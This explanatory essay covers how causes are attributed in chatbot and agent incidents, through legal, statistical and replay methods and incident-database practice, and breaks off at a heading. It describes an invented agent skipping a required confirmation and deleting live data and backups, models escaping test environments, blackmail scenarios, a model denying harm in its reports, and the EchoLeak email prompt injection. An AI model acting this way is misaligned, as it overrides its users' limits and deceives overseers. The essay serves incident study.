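# Attributing Causes in Documented Chatbot and Agent Incidents

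## What has to be decided after a chatbot or agent incident

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system is linked to actual harm, such as an injury, a financial loss or a destroyed database. An event that could have led to harm but did not is a hazard. The OECD policy paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes the same distinction. The systems involved include chatbots, which answer in text, and agents, which also act through tools, for example by running commands or changing files. After an incident, somebody usually has to explain why it happened, and editors of incident databases, courts and the companies involved often give different answers about the same event.

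An invented case shows how that can happen. An online shop subscribes to a data-management agent. A software vendor sells the agent, which runs on a language model trained by an AI lab. To save time, the shop's engineer connects the agent with an administrator's password, which lets it do anything on the shop's servers. The vendor's terms forbid customers to connect the agent to live data, and the shop's standing instructions to the agent include the line "ask before deleting anything". An employee asks the agent to tidy up the old customer records. The agent finds two customer tables and writes in its working notes that one looks like a leftover copy and that asking would hold up the job. It then deletes that table, which is the live one. The backups were on the same server under the same password, and the agent had deleted them a minute earlier as duplicates.

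The developer builds the model, the deployer offers it in a product or service, and the user uses that product or service. In the invented case these are the lab, the vendor and the shop. One company can hold two of the roles. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI, which both develops and deploys ChatGPT; if OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurer, the insurer is the deployer and its customers are the users. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit public catalogue of AI harms, uses "deployer" more loosely. Its editors' manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), counts as a deployer anyone who "selected, operated, implemented, authorized, or intentionally used" the system, so an editor there could list the shop as a deployer.

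### Five labels for one deletion

A design flaw is a fault in a product that a feasible different design would have avoided. The vendor relied on a sentence in the agent's instructions to prevent deletions, when ordinary code could have blocked the command until a person confirmed it. To establish a design flaw, an investigator needs the system's documentation, the record of changes between versions, the logs of the scaffolding (the code that passes text between user, model and tools), and some proof that the safer design was practical. The fix is a change to the product, which then protects every customer. Even the maker may struggle to find the flaw. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together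 have caused the problem.

The vendor would more likely call this user error, a mistake by the person using or configuring the system, without intent to harm. The engineer handed over too powerful a password, and the employee typed a vague request. Ezell and colleagues include both problems, as excessive tool access and an unclear task, in their list of things that go wrong around an agent. The evidence for user error is the prompt, the permission settings and any warnings the user had seen, and the fix is training and clearer instructions. But if many users make the same mistake, the product may be at fault. Hoffmann describes the US road-safety regulator's investigation of crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Drivers had stopped paying attention, but the regulator attributed this partly to the manufacturers' design choices. In many of the crashes, the system had handed back control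 less than a second before impact.

Misuse is use against the system's stated rules or purpose, whether or not the user meant to harm others. The shop broke the vendor's terms, so its conduct counts as misuse, but only in this broad sense. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reserves the word for a user who intentionally instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and nobody at the shop did that. Under the broad definition, a company can call more conduct misuse by forbidding more in its terms. Evidence of misuse includes the terms themselves, proof that the user knew of them, and prompts that try to get around a safeguard. A misused system may be working exactly as designed, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, so the usual fixes are to restrict access, monitor use or train the model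 to refuse. These fixes can also block legitimate use. Hoffmann notes that a filter that stops a model from writing phishing emails will probably stop some honest emails too.

The agent's remark that asking would hold up the job suggests misalignment, which is a model's disposition to act against what its developer or user intends or would accept, as distinct from a lack of ability or false information. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and they call the harm a mistake if the system does not realise what its output will do. They use "know" in a deliberately broad sense. The invented agent may have done both, since it misidentified the table and also skipped a check it had orders to make. One deletion cannot establish a disposition, so an investigator would want to read the agent's written reasoning. The investigator would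 also want to re-run the same situation many times with the facts altered, because written reasoning does not always match what drives a model's output. The fix for misalignment is different training, with monitoring and access limits in case the training fails.

Operational failure covers faults in the model's surroundings, such as permissions, network isolation, monitoring or review. The shop kept its backups where the agent could reach them and had nobody watching. Investigators can usually prove this kind of failure from configuration files and access records, and the fixes (narrower permissions, separate backups) are often the cheapest available. But some barrier could have stopped almost any accident, so finding an operational failure is a poor reason to stop looking for other causes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 about four incidents in which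 its models had broken into real systems during security tests. It believed that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them, but still held that the models should behave well when other protections fail.

Several labels can apply to the same incident. Shah and colleagues describe their risk areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and the five labels here have gaps too. A plain mistake by a model has no label of its own. The remedies that Shah and colleagues list for mistakes include more capable models, staged release and automatic checks on an agent's actions, and most of these are matters of design or operation. An attack by an outsider, such as one using instructions hidden in an email that the agent reads, also needs separate treatment. Ezell and colleagues deal with the overlap by treating an incident as a chain, in which the agent's last error arises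 from earlier choices about the system and its setting. They would classify each factor in whatever way best helps to find a remedy. This seems sensible, because a wrong label can lead to the wrong remedy. If the real trouble is a model that skips checks under time pressure, retraining the shop's staff won't prevent another customer from losing a database.

### What happened, why, and who must pay

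After an incident, people often confuse three questions. The first is what happened, meaning the sequence of events: which command ran, when, under whose password, and how many records were lost. The second is why it happened, meaning what would have gone differently without some factor, and there are formal tests for this. The third is who must pay or change something, which also depends on contracts, statutes and bargaining power.

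Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The vendor might refund the shop because a refund costs less than a dispute, and never explain why the table vanished. Everyone might agree that the product lacked a confirmation step, but the shop might still recover nothing because its contract caps the vendor's liability. Or the vendor might add the step while insisting that the engineer was at fault. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) openly separates fixes from fault in this way, stating that many factors contributed but that the company would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

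The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* asks companies to explain what happened, why, and what they have done to repair the harm and prevent another incident. Its first example concerns a security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy in a Californian shopping centre in 2016. The manufacturer, Knightscope, gave its account of the collision, described the robot's sensors and apologised, but offered few details about prevention. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents in the database and found that having an identifiable responsible party was not associated with better accountability. Many incidents in which a large technology company was both developer and deployer drew little or no formal response, while incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, prompted the strongest demands for new laws.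 They warn that the sample is skewed, so the pattern may not hold for AI incidents in general.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

A database editor works from public information, mainly press reports, legal allegations and companies' own disclosures, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to record documented allegations without adjudicating every factual claim, and to remember that an "implicated" system need not be the sole cause or have a proven defect. Richards and colleagues found official company responses for only 5.8% of the incidents added since the database began collecting such responses in 2023. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that as of May 2026 neither the European Union's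 AI Act nor California's law on frontier developers required authorities to publish the incident reports they receive. Editors therefore rely largely on news, which over-represents sudden, dramatic events reported in English. In the invented case, an editor might have only an angry post by the engineer and a short statement by the vendor. The editor could report that the agent reportedly deleted the records, but would not have enough information to choose among the five labels.

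A court can order the parties to produce evidence that an editor never sees. Hoffmann gives the example of an algorithm that Arkansas used to set hours of home care for disabled people. Many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the software's vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the program. It had mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, producing wrong results for more than 19% of beneficiaries. But a court decides only the claims and evidence that the parties put before it. If the shop sues the vendor over the missing confirmation step and nobody raises the model's training, the judgment will not address misalignment, however much it contributed to the incident.

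The developer's investigators have far more evidence to work with. They can read the full transcripts, re-run the model and compare versions, though a deployer may hold some of the logs and some information may be permanently lost. They also have an interest in the answer. Ezell and colleagues write that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. One reason, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), is that the data that would make a product safer is also evidence in a product-liability case. One would therefore expect developers to favour labels that place the fault outside the model. In July 2026 Anthropic called its test incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the test set-up around the model. In September, after closer study, it changed the diagnosis to misalignment and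 conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. The company deserves some credit for a revision against its own interest, but the episode also shows how much outsiders depend on the company's willingness to re-examine its findings.

### Allegation, ruling, settlement, finding

In the most serious cases, the public often first learns of a proposed cause from a lawsuit. How much weight that claim deserves depends on how far the suit has progressed. A complaint contains one side's allegations. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's suit alleging that the design of OpenAI's chatbot led to her daughter's death. The filing shows what she claims and what she will have to prove.

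In an American court, the defendant usually next asks the judge to dismiss the suit. The judge generally assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. A refusal to dismiss can therefore settle an important legal point, such as whether product-liability law can apply to a chatbot at all, and it lets both sides demand documents and question witnesses. It does not establish that the chatbot caused anything, because no one has yet tested the facts.

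A settlement ends the dispute by contract, commonly without the defendant admitting anything. The sum, if known, reflects legal costs, publicity and the risk of losing as well as the strength of the claim. Of these outcomes, only a finding after trial requires a judge or jury to weigh both sides' evidence on what caused the harm. In most civil cases, they decide whether the plaintiff's account is more likely than not to be true. The finding is binding only on the claims in that case, and an appeal court may overturn it.

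News coverage tends to group lawsuits, settlements and court rulings together. The summary of Stan (2026), *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, lists a suit by Florida against OpenAI, a settlement by the companion-chatbot company Character.AI, and court decisions that denied chatbots the protection of Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for what others post. None of these is a finding that a chatbot caused a harm. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors to use "allegedly" or "reportedly" for a pending suit, to keep the same caution after a settlement without admission, and to make a direct statement only when a court or regulator has formally found a violation or the company admits the event. If the shop's suit survived a motion to dismiss and the vendor then paid an undisclosed sum, an editor following these rules would still write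 that a design flaw had allegedly led to the deletion.

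## Gathering the evidence and testing what caused the harm

To turn an allegation into a finding, an investigator needs a record of what the system did and a way to test which factors made a difference. Public reports can be unreliable. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) had AI agents check 253 reported agent incidents against the most detailed source available, such as a company's post-mortem or the victim's own account. They corrected 76 of the records, usually a number, a date or a model name, and two more conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, a headline had blamed an AI agent for wiping a completed season of a Swedish TV series, but the broadcaster investigated and found that people had made the mistake.

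### The evidence and who holds it

The table lists the evidence an investigator would want about the online shop's lost customer records. Most of the items come from Ezell and colleagues, who group them into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools.

| Evidence | What it can show | Usual holder | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, with prompts, written reasoning and tool outputs | What the agent had read before it acted, and the reasons it gave | Deployer or developer | Short storage periods, privacy rules |
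| System prompt and scaffolding code | Standing instructions, and checks that should have blocked the action | Deployer or developer | Trade secrecy, later changes |
| Model version and settings | Whether a re-run uses the same model | Developer | Unannounced update or retirement |
| Training records and change logs | Whether an update introduced the behaviour | Developer | Trade secrecy |
| Tool permissions and account settings | What the agent was able to do | User or deployer | Nobody saved them before changing them |
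| Action logs, and the state of the tools before and after | Which commands ran and what they changed | User or deployer | Logging switched off |
| Earlier warnings, risk reviews and approvals | What people knew beforehand | Each company, internally | Fear of liability, or nobody wrote them down |

No party in the invented case has all of this. The shop knows which password its engineer used and has the server's logs. The vendor has the agent's standing instructions and probably the transcript, and the lab has the model itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that an investigator's access limits the conclusions more than the type of system does. They imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer can examine the training data and link the behaviour to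 poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm can compare prompts, documents and tool records but cannot see inside the model, so its finding deserves only medium confidence. A regulator that sees only inputs and outputs can show that the bad advice was systematic. It cannot tell whether the advice came from the model or from what the model was reading, and it then learns that the developer has already updated the model.

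The exact text a model received just before a harmful action is usually lost once the request ends, unless somebody logged it. Training data and the model's weights (its trained parameters) last much longer, but the developer keeps them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the injured party therefore often has the least access to the evidence that would best explain the incident.

Companies have some good reasons for keeping less, since transcripts contain personal data and storage costs money. As of May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A shop that noticed its loss after five weeks might find the transcript gone. Late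 discovery is a real possibility because automatic monitors miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Ezell and colleagues would keep a limited default period, extend it when an incident needs further investigation, and store logs for longer from the start for agents that can, for example, make purchases through a user's account. The EU's AI Act requires automatic event logs, but only for the systems it classes as high-risk.

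Technical logs also leave out people's earlier decisions. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to preserve records of design changes, safeguards, assumptions about risk, and who could approve or escalate a decision. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, uses aviation as its model because crash investigators almost always examine the maintenance schedules, training, and communication failures behind the immediate technical fault. In the shop's case, the most useful document might be a colleague's email, sent a month before the deletion, objecting to the administrator's password.

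People outside the companies usually can't get most of what the table lists. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, accept that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of an AI incident, and have experts infer the likely ones. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 agent-related events and labelled missing information so that readers don't mistake it for a negative finding.

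### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

The next step is to list possible causes. Ezell and colleagues made a three-part list modelled on methods from other safety-critical fields, such as the aviation scheme for tracing an accident from the crew's unsafe act back through supervision to the airline's organisation.

System factors stay the same from one job to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffolding. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available in a particular job. The shop's vague request and the password that gave too much access are both contextual factors.

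Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the job. It can fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a sound plan incorrectly. An agent that adds payments to a website might overlook existing code, or not realise that subscriptions bill customers repeatedly. It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available, or leave out the error handling. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for faults visible in outputs and actions, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

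Each kind of factor needs different evidence. Permissions and user prompts mainly help identify contextual factors, while change logs mainly help identify system factors. The model's written reasoning and actions can be relevant to all three kinds, so losing the transcript greatly weakens an investigation.

The framework's worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025 and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify a system factor (Copilot's filters caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output) and a contextual one (strangers could send text to an inbox that Copilot read). They could not identify the cognitive error. Copilot may have mistaken the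 hidden commands for the user's own, or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Those faults need different fixes, and investigators would need the logs and the model's reasoning to tell them apart.

Later work has not replaced this framework, and Sidhu and colleagues still describe the analysis of AI incidents as nascent. They also found that official reporting forms differ widely in how they treat cause. On the European Commission's template, reporters describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave the root cause for a final report. On the OECD's, they state from the outset whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and choose from categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. The Commission's approach seems better suited to a first report, because someone who must pick a category on the first day can only pick one that fits the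 first account of events. The factors that Ezell and colleagues list are also hypotheses at that stage and need to be tested.

### The but-for test

A factor is a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Courts also count a factor if the harm would have happened later without it, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*. Applying the test to the shop means removing one factor at a time and asking whether the live table would have survived. It would have survived without the agent's command, and without the administrator's password. It would also have survived if the vendor's software had required confirmation, or if the employee had named the right table. Separate backups would have prevented the permanent loss but not the deletion, so whether their absence was a but-for cause depends on which harm the investigator is trying to explain.

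By this test, the agent, the engineer, the vendor, the employee and whoever decided to buy the product all contributed to the harm. The law limits this list to proximate causes, those close and foreseeable enough to carry liability. It has further rules for later acts that break the causal chain and for fault shared by several parties.

Wang and colleagues turned the but-for test into an experiment. For each incident they built an offline copy that contained the hazard the report blamed, and a control that was meant to differ only in lacking it. They ran current models in both, usually three times each, and had ordinary code check whether harm had occurred. If h is the harm and H the hazard, the hazard's effect on a given model is

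Pr(h | do(H)) − Pr(h | do(not H)),

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the hazard instead of merely observing it. Across 108 copies of 96 incidents, the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it.

One offline copy was based on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents found each other during a security test, coordinated on a message board and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues put 70 agents in separate containers and gave half of them a task they could not finish because their decryption key had gone to another agent. When one line of the configuration listed a board where agents could post, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests for their key. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of the 70 agents posted. This is good evidence that the listing led to the coordination,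 but weaker evidence about the attack, because the agents escaped their test environment through flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure that the copy could not include.

Wang and colleagues also looked for causes within single runs. They took 208 runs that had ended in harm, returned to the first harmful step, and had the same model choose again after one change. The changes included removing the user's request for that step, showing the hazard just beforehand, and repeating a rule in the user's message. A change counted as a cause if it at least halved the rate of harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. At least one change passed in 118 runs, and two or more passed in 62 of those. The count of 62 may be slightly too high, since an early warning and a late warning about the same hazard were separate changes. Even so, it is consistent with applying the but-for test on paper, where several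 factors usually pass.

### Degree of responsibility

The but-for test fails when a harm has a backup cause. Suppose the agent's account belonged to two user groups, and either group's permission was enough to delete tables. If one permission were removed, the other would still allow the deletion, so neither is a but-for cause, although the permissions obviously mattered. A company that carelessly granted both permissions could therefore pass a test it would have failed by granting only one. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating systems of many agents, describes the same problem, in which removing any single agent has almost no effect on the outcome because the causes are redundant.

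In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure a factor's degree of responsibility by how many other facts must change before the factor becomes decisive. If the smallest such number is k, the degree of responsibility is 1/(1+k). A factor that is not a cause scores 0. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each vote scores 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any single vote is decisive, so k is 5 and each vote scores 1/6.

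When the shop has a single permission, the deletion needs both the agent's command and that permission. Removing either one saves the table with no other change, so k is 0 for both, and each scores 1/(1+0) = 1. With two permissions, the deletion needs the command and at least one permission. The first permission is decisive only if the investigator removes the second. That is one change, so k is 1 and the first permission scores 1/(1+1) = 1/2. The second scores 1/2 for the same reason. The command is still decisive by itself, so it scores 1.

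The scores add up to 2 in both versions. This is valid because the degrees are not shares and need not sum to one, as Du and Chen (2026) stress in *Audita*, which applies the measure to groups of AI agents and robots. An investigator who wants shares can use the Shapley value, which *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies to the steps of an agent's run. To calculate it, the investigator adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes when it is added. The command and the two permissions can be added in six orders. The command completes the harm in four of them and each permission in one.

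| Version | Factor | But-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permission | Command | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| One permission | Permission | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two permissions, either sufficient | Command | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |
| Two permissions, either sufficient | Each permission | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Neither measure tracks carelessness. If the shop had left ten permissions open, each sufficient on its own, each would score 1/10, even though the shop would have been more careless. The investigator could treat all ten as one factor, "the shop's permissions", which would score 1 again, but then the result depends on how the investigator divides up the facts.

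Chockler and Halpern show how much this can matter with an example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. A crude model that records only who threw assigns each throw a responsibility of 1/2. A fuller model that also records whose rock hit the bottle assigns Billy's throw 0. Similarly, if the shop's agent had found two passwords and the server's log showed which one it used, the other would no longer count as a cause. Without that log, both passwords might be assigned some responsibility.

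Researchers also disagree about a technical point in the formula. A later version of the underlying definition of cause lets the investigator hold other facts fixed but not change them. *HANSARD* concludes that 1/(1+k) no longer applies, because there are no changed facts to count. Du and Chen also use the later definition, but they count the factors that must be removed together to prevent the harm, add any facts held fixed, and divide 1 by the total. This again gives 1/2 for the two permissions.

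### Harms that also happen without the product

These calculations assume that the investigator knows how the parts fit together. That is realistic for a server that checks permissions. It is not realistic for depression or self-harm, which also affect people who have never used a chatbot. For such harms the evidence is often a comparison of groups. Relative risk, or RR, is the frequency of the harm among people exposed to the product, divided by its frequency among people without that exposure. *Causality and Association* (2007) gives the usual formula for the probability that a case among exposed people is due to the exposure:

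(RR − 1) / RR.

A hypothetical example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that in a year 20 in every 10,000 non-users suffer a harm, compared with 30 in every 10,000 users. The relative risk (RR) is 30/20, or 1.5. About 20 of the 30 cases among users would have happened anyway and 10 are extra, so the probability that a given user's case is extra is 10/30, or 1/3. With 60 cases among users, RR would be 3, 40 of the cases would be extra, and the probability would be 2/3. With 40 cases, RR would be 2 and the probability 1/2. A claimant who relies on this formula alone to meet the civil standard of "more likely than not" therefore needs an RR above 2.

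The formula requires no confounding, meaning that users and non-users must not differ in other ways that affect the harm. If lonely people use a companion chatbot more and also become depressed more often, RR will exceed 1 even if the chatbot has no effect on depression.

It also requires that exposure never prevents the harm. In the example with 20 and 30 cases, suppose the chatbot prevented 10 of the original 20 cases and caused 20 new ones. The total is still 30, but the true probability that the chatbot caused a given case is 20/30, or 2/3, rather than 1/3. In the extreme case, it prevented all 20 and caused all 30, so the probability is 1. Without this assumption, an RR of 1.5 shows only that the probability is between 1/3 and 1. The assumption looks doubtful for chatbots, since the same product might comfort one user and harm another.

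*The Probability of Causation* (2017) argues that population data can at best give bounds. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, explains one practical consequence. Because the formula gives a lower bound, a relative risk below 2 does not disprove causation. A court should weigh the figure together with everything else it knows about the person, who may not be typical of the group.

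The formula can also mislead when exposure changes the timing of cases. If exposure moves every case from December to the previous March, and researchers count cases by calendar year, both groups have the same total. RR is then 1 and the formula gives 0, yet the exposure hastened every case, which courts count as causing it. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* shows this failure with an imaginary group of four people. Any real RR is also an estimate, and *Causality and Association* mentions a stricter proposal that would also require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 2.

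### Re-running the model

An investigator can often put a model back in the same situation, whereas a patient can't relive the same week without the drug. In resampling, the investigator stops a recorded transcript at a chosen point and lets the model continue from there many times, often with one piece of evidence altered. The investigator decides which runs get the alteration, so confounding is much less of a worry than in a comparison of users with non-users.

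Suppose an investigator stops the shop's transcript just before the deletion and runs 100 continuations of each of four versions. All the rates here are invented.

| Version of the transcript | Runs in which the agent deletes the live table |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70 of 100 |
| Neutral sentence added | 68 of 100 |
| Table labelled as live customer data | 7 of 100 |
| Rule about asking first repeated just before the step | 35 of 100 |

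Adding the neutral sentence, which tests whether any extra text would have changed the outcome, makes little difference. Adding the label cuts deletions from 70 to 7. With the missing label as the exposure, the RR is 10, and the probability of causation is 9/10 if adding the label never provokes a deletion. This would suggest that the agent mostly made a mistake about which table was live. If it had deleted the clearly labelled table in 65 runs, the case for misalignment would be much stronger. Repeating the rule also halves the deletion rate, so the way the agent received its instructions is a cause as well.

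Investigators can test a model's stated reasons in a similar way. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied test scenarios in which models commit blackmail, and found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had little effect on whether they did so. Someone reading one transcript could easily have concluded the opposite. AI judges that only read transcripts also do badly. On a 2025 benchmark Shah cites, the best of them identified the step that caused a failure about 14% of the time. Resampling also contributed to the change in Anthropic's diagnosis of its own models' break-ins in September 2026.

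The method has serious limits. A hosted model can give different answers even at its least random setting, because the number of requests the server handles together can slightly change the arithmetic. One re-run therefore proves little, and even a series of runs without harm may be too short. Wang and colleagues calculate that no harm in 15 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 20%. Re-running an early step also re-runs every later one, so an irrelevant step can appear to matter. Shah deals with this by looking for the latest step at which a fresh choice still changes the outcome. If a support agent falls for a trick message, decides on a refund and then issues it, this rule should select the decision rather than the command that carried it out.

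The original model may also be unavailable, because developers sometimes update or withdraw a model without telling outside investigators. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties each observed behaviour to the exact model version and configuration. Testing a substitute model can change the result. In 51 of the 108 copies that Wang and colleagues built, the five current models caused no harm in the main runs. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of those 51 with the same set-up.

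A replay can differ from the original in other ways. Anthropic warns that inserted evidence and simulated tool responses cannot perfectly reproduce the original setting, and that a model restarted midway may just continue harmful behaviour already in the transcript. Writing text into a model's reasoning is also risky, because Macar and colleagues found that such edits had small and unstable effects compared with passages sampled from the model itself.

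Incomplete reports also make incidents harder to reproduce. Eleven of the copies that had produced no harm lacked a product detail that the reports had omitted, such as whether the chat window displays images. Twelve never reproduced at all. One of them was EchoLeak, where the last model tested labeled the hidden instructions an attack and refused to follow them. Microsoft had confirmed and fixed that vulnerability, so a failed replay is not enough to refute a report.

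Researchers disagree about how far to rely on the model's own account. Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Wang and colleagues do not accept such accounts as evidence of cause. In their tests of one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs. It is probably safest to take hypotheses from the model's account and test them with re-runs.

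### Why a cause is not yet a culprit

Even if all of these tests gave clear results, the shop, the vendor and the lab could still disagree. In the single-permission version, the agent's command, the engineer's password and the missing confirmation step each pass the but-for test and score 1.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their measure of responsibility, and they define blame separately, by what a person knew before acting. In one example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and kill him, but only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor who causes a death with a drug may bear no blame if he did not know of its side effects, unless a court decides that he should have known. The blame on the shop's engineer would depend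 largely on whether she had read the vendor's terms, and we cannot learn that by re-running the model.

Causing harm is different from breaking a rule. Du and Chen follow negligence law in asking separately about duty, breach, causation and harm. The employee who typed the vague request helped cause the deletion but may have broken no rule. If the engineer had also missed a deadline for changing the password, she would have breached a duty without affecting the outcome.

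People also tend to pick out whichever cause seems abnormal. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a refined definition of cause that takes normality into account, because normality is known to affect which causes people name. The deletion will look like the agent's fault if most of the vendor's customers connect the agent with an administrator's password, and like the engineer's if hardly any do, even though the transcript, the permissions and every score are the same in both cases.

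## Recording the cause in a public incident database

The editor of a public incident database can't run any of these tests. She works from press reports, often while the parties are still arguing. Suppose that on Monday a technology site quotes the online shop's engineer, who says an AI agent wiped the company's customer records. On Thursday a trade newsletter prints the vendor's reply that the engineer had connected the agent to live data with an administrator's password, against the vendor's terms.

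Both articles could be submitted to the AI Incident Database, which had collected 6,173 reports by May 2026. McGregor explains that anyone can submit a report. People review it, and then people and machines classify it.

### Whether the event qualifies

In the October 2026 version of their guide, Atherton and McGregor have the editor check five things: whether there was a specific event, whether she can identify an AI system, whether the system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is good enough. She applies the but-for test of causation loosely and accepts a probable answer. The shop's deletion passes this test. If a company exposes data collected for an AI project because of a fault in its ordinary access controls, the event does not pass, because no AI component caused the exposure.

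The harm doesn't have to be severe, but it must go beyond inconvenience. A made-up legal citation normally counts as an incident once a lawyer files it in court, but not if someone catches it in a private draft. A chatbot outage doesn't count, even if thousands of users complain, unless it leads to more serious harm, such as interrupting emergency care.

The database also counts some near misses as incidents. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, the event qualifies because an outside factor prevented the injury, but it usually doesn't qualify if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The OECD would call the first case a hazard, so the two organisations' incident counts do not measure the same thing.

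### One incident or several

The shop's two articles describe one event, so the editor attaches both to a single incident record. A later lawsuit or official inquiry would go there too. If the vendor's agent deletes another customer's records a month later, that is a separate event, and the editor may file it as a variant of the first. A variant must involve the same system, similar causes and similar harms, so the editor has to form a view of the cause before anyone has coded it. If the system is unknown in either event, or the mechanisms differ substantially, Atherton and McGregor consider it safer to link the two records as related.

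Paeth and colleagues reviewed the database when it held more than 750 incidents, along with two taxonomies that researchers had applied to it. They found four recurring difficulties, three of which concern where an incident begins and ends:

- **Time.** In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty components entered the process. The harm also has no clear end, since many children went into foster care.
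- **Repetition.** The same car model may crash many times for different reasons, such as braking unexpectedly on a highway or misreading a stop sign. Reports often lack the technical detail to tell these crashes apart.
- **Harm to society.** YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say that any one viewer suffered harm, although the effect on public debate could be serious.

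The fourth difficulty is uncertainty about the facts, including the cause.

The editors have partial remedies for the first three problems. They can use variants for repeated events, and they index harms to society even without an identifiable victim. They can keep one record for a whole disinformation campaign and another for a single deepfake within it. But one record may then cover thousands of families and another a single collision, so the number of records is a poor measure of the number of people harmed.

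### A record without a field for the cause

The editor next fills in four fields about the parties and the technology.

| Field | Entry for the shop | What the editor has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged developer | The AI lab, if a source names it | She may not guess the developer from its market share |
| Alleged deployer | The shop, and possibly the vendor | The database's broad definition can cover both |
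| Alleged harmed parties | The shop, and its customers if they lost something | She should choose the narrowest accurate group |
| Implicated systems | The vendor's product, plus the class "AI agent systems" | The class requires evidence of consequential actions, whatever the marketing calls the product |

None of these fields records the cause. The editor can describe the mechanism in a summary of about 500 characters, where she might write that the agent reportedly deleted the records after an engineer gave it administrator access. Atherton and McGregor also suggest looking at an incident as misuse, failure or a security problem, but allow these categories to overlap. McGregor points out that misuse and security overlap heavily, because when a user gets past a hosted model's safeguards, the misuse is also a security incident.

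Cause labels come from separate taxonomies, fixed sets of fields and categories that researchers apply to finished records. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* showed three in use in September 2026: one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), one called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), and one from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET labels and 188 with GMF labels in 2024, while the database's MIT page covered 988 incidents in 2026.

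### CSET's test for AI harm

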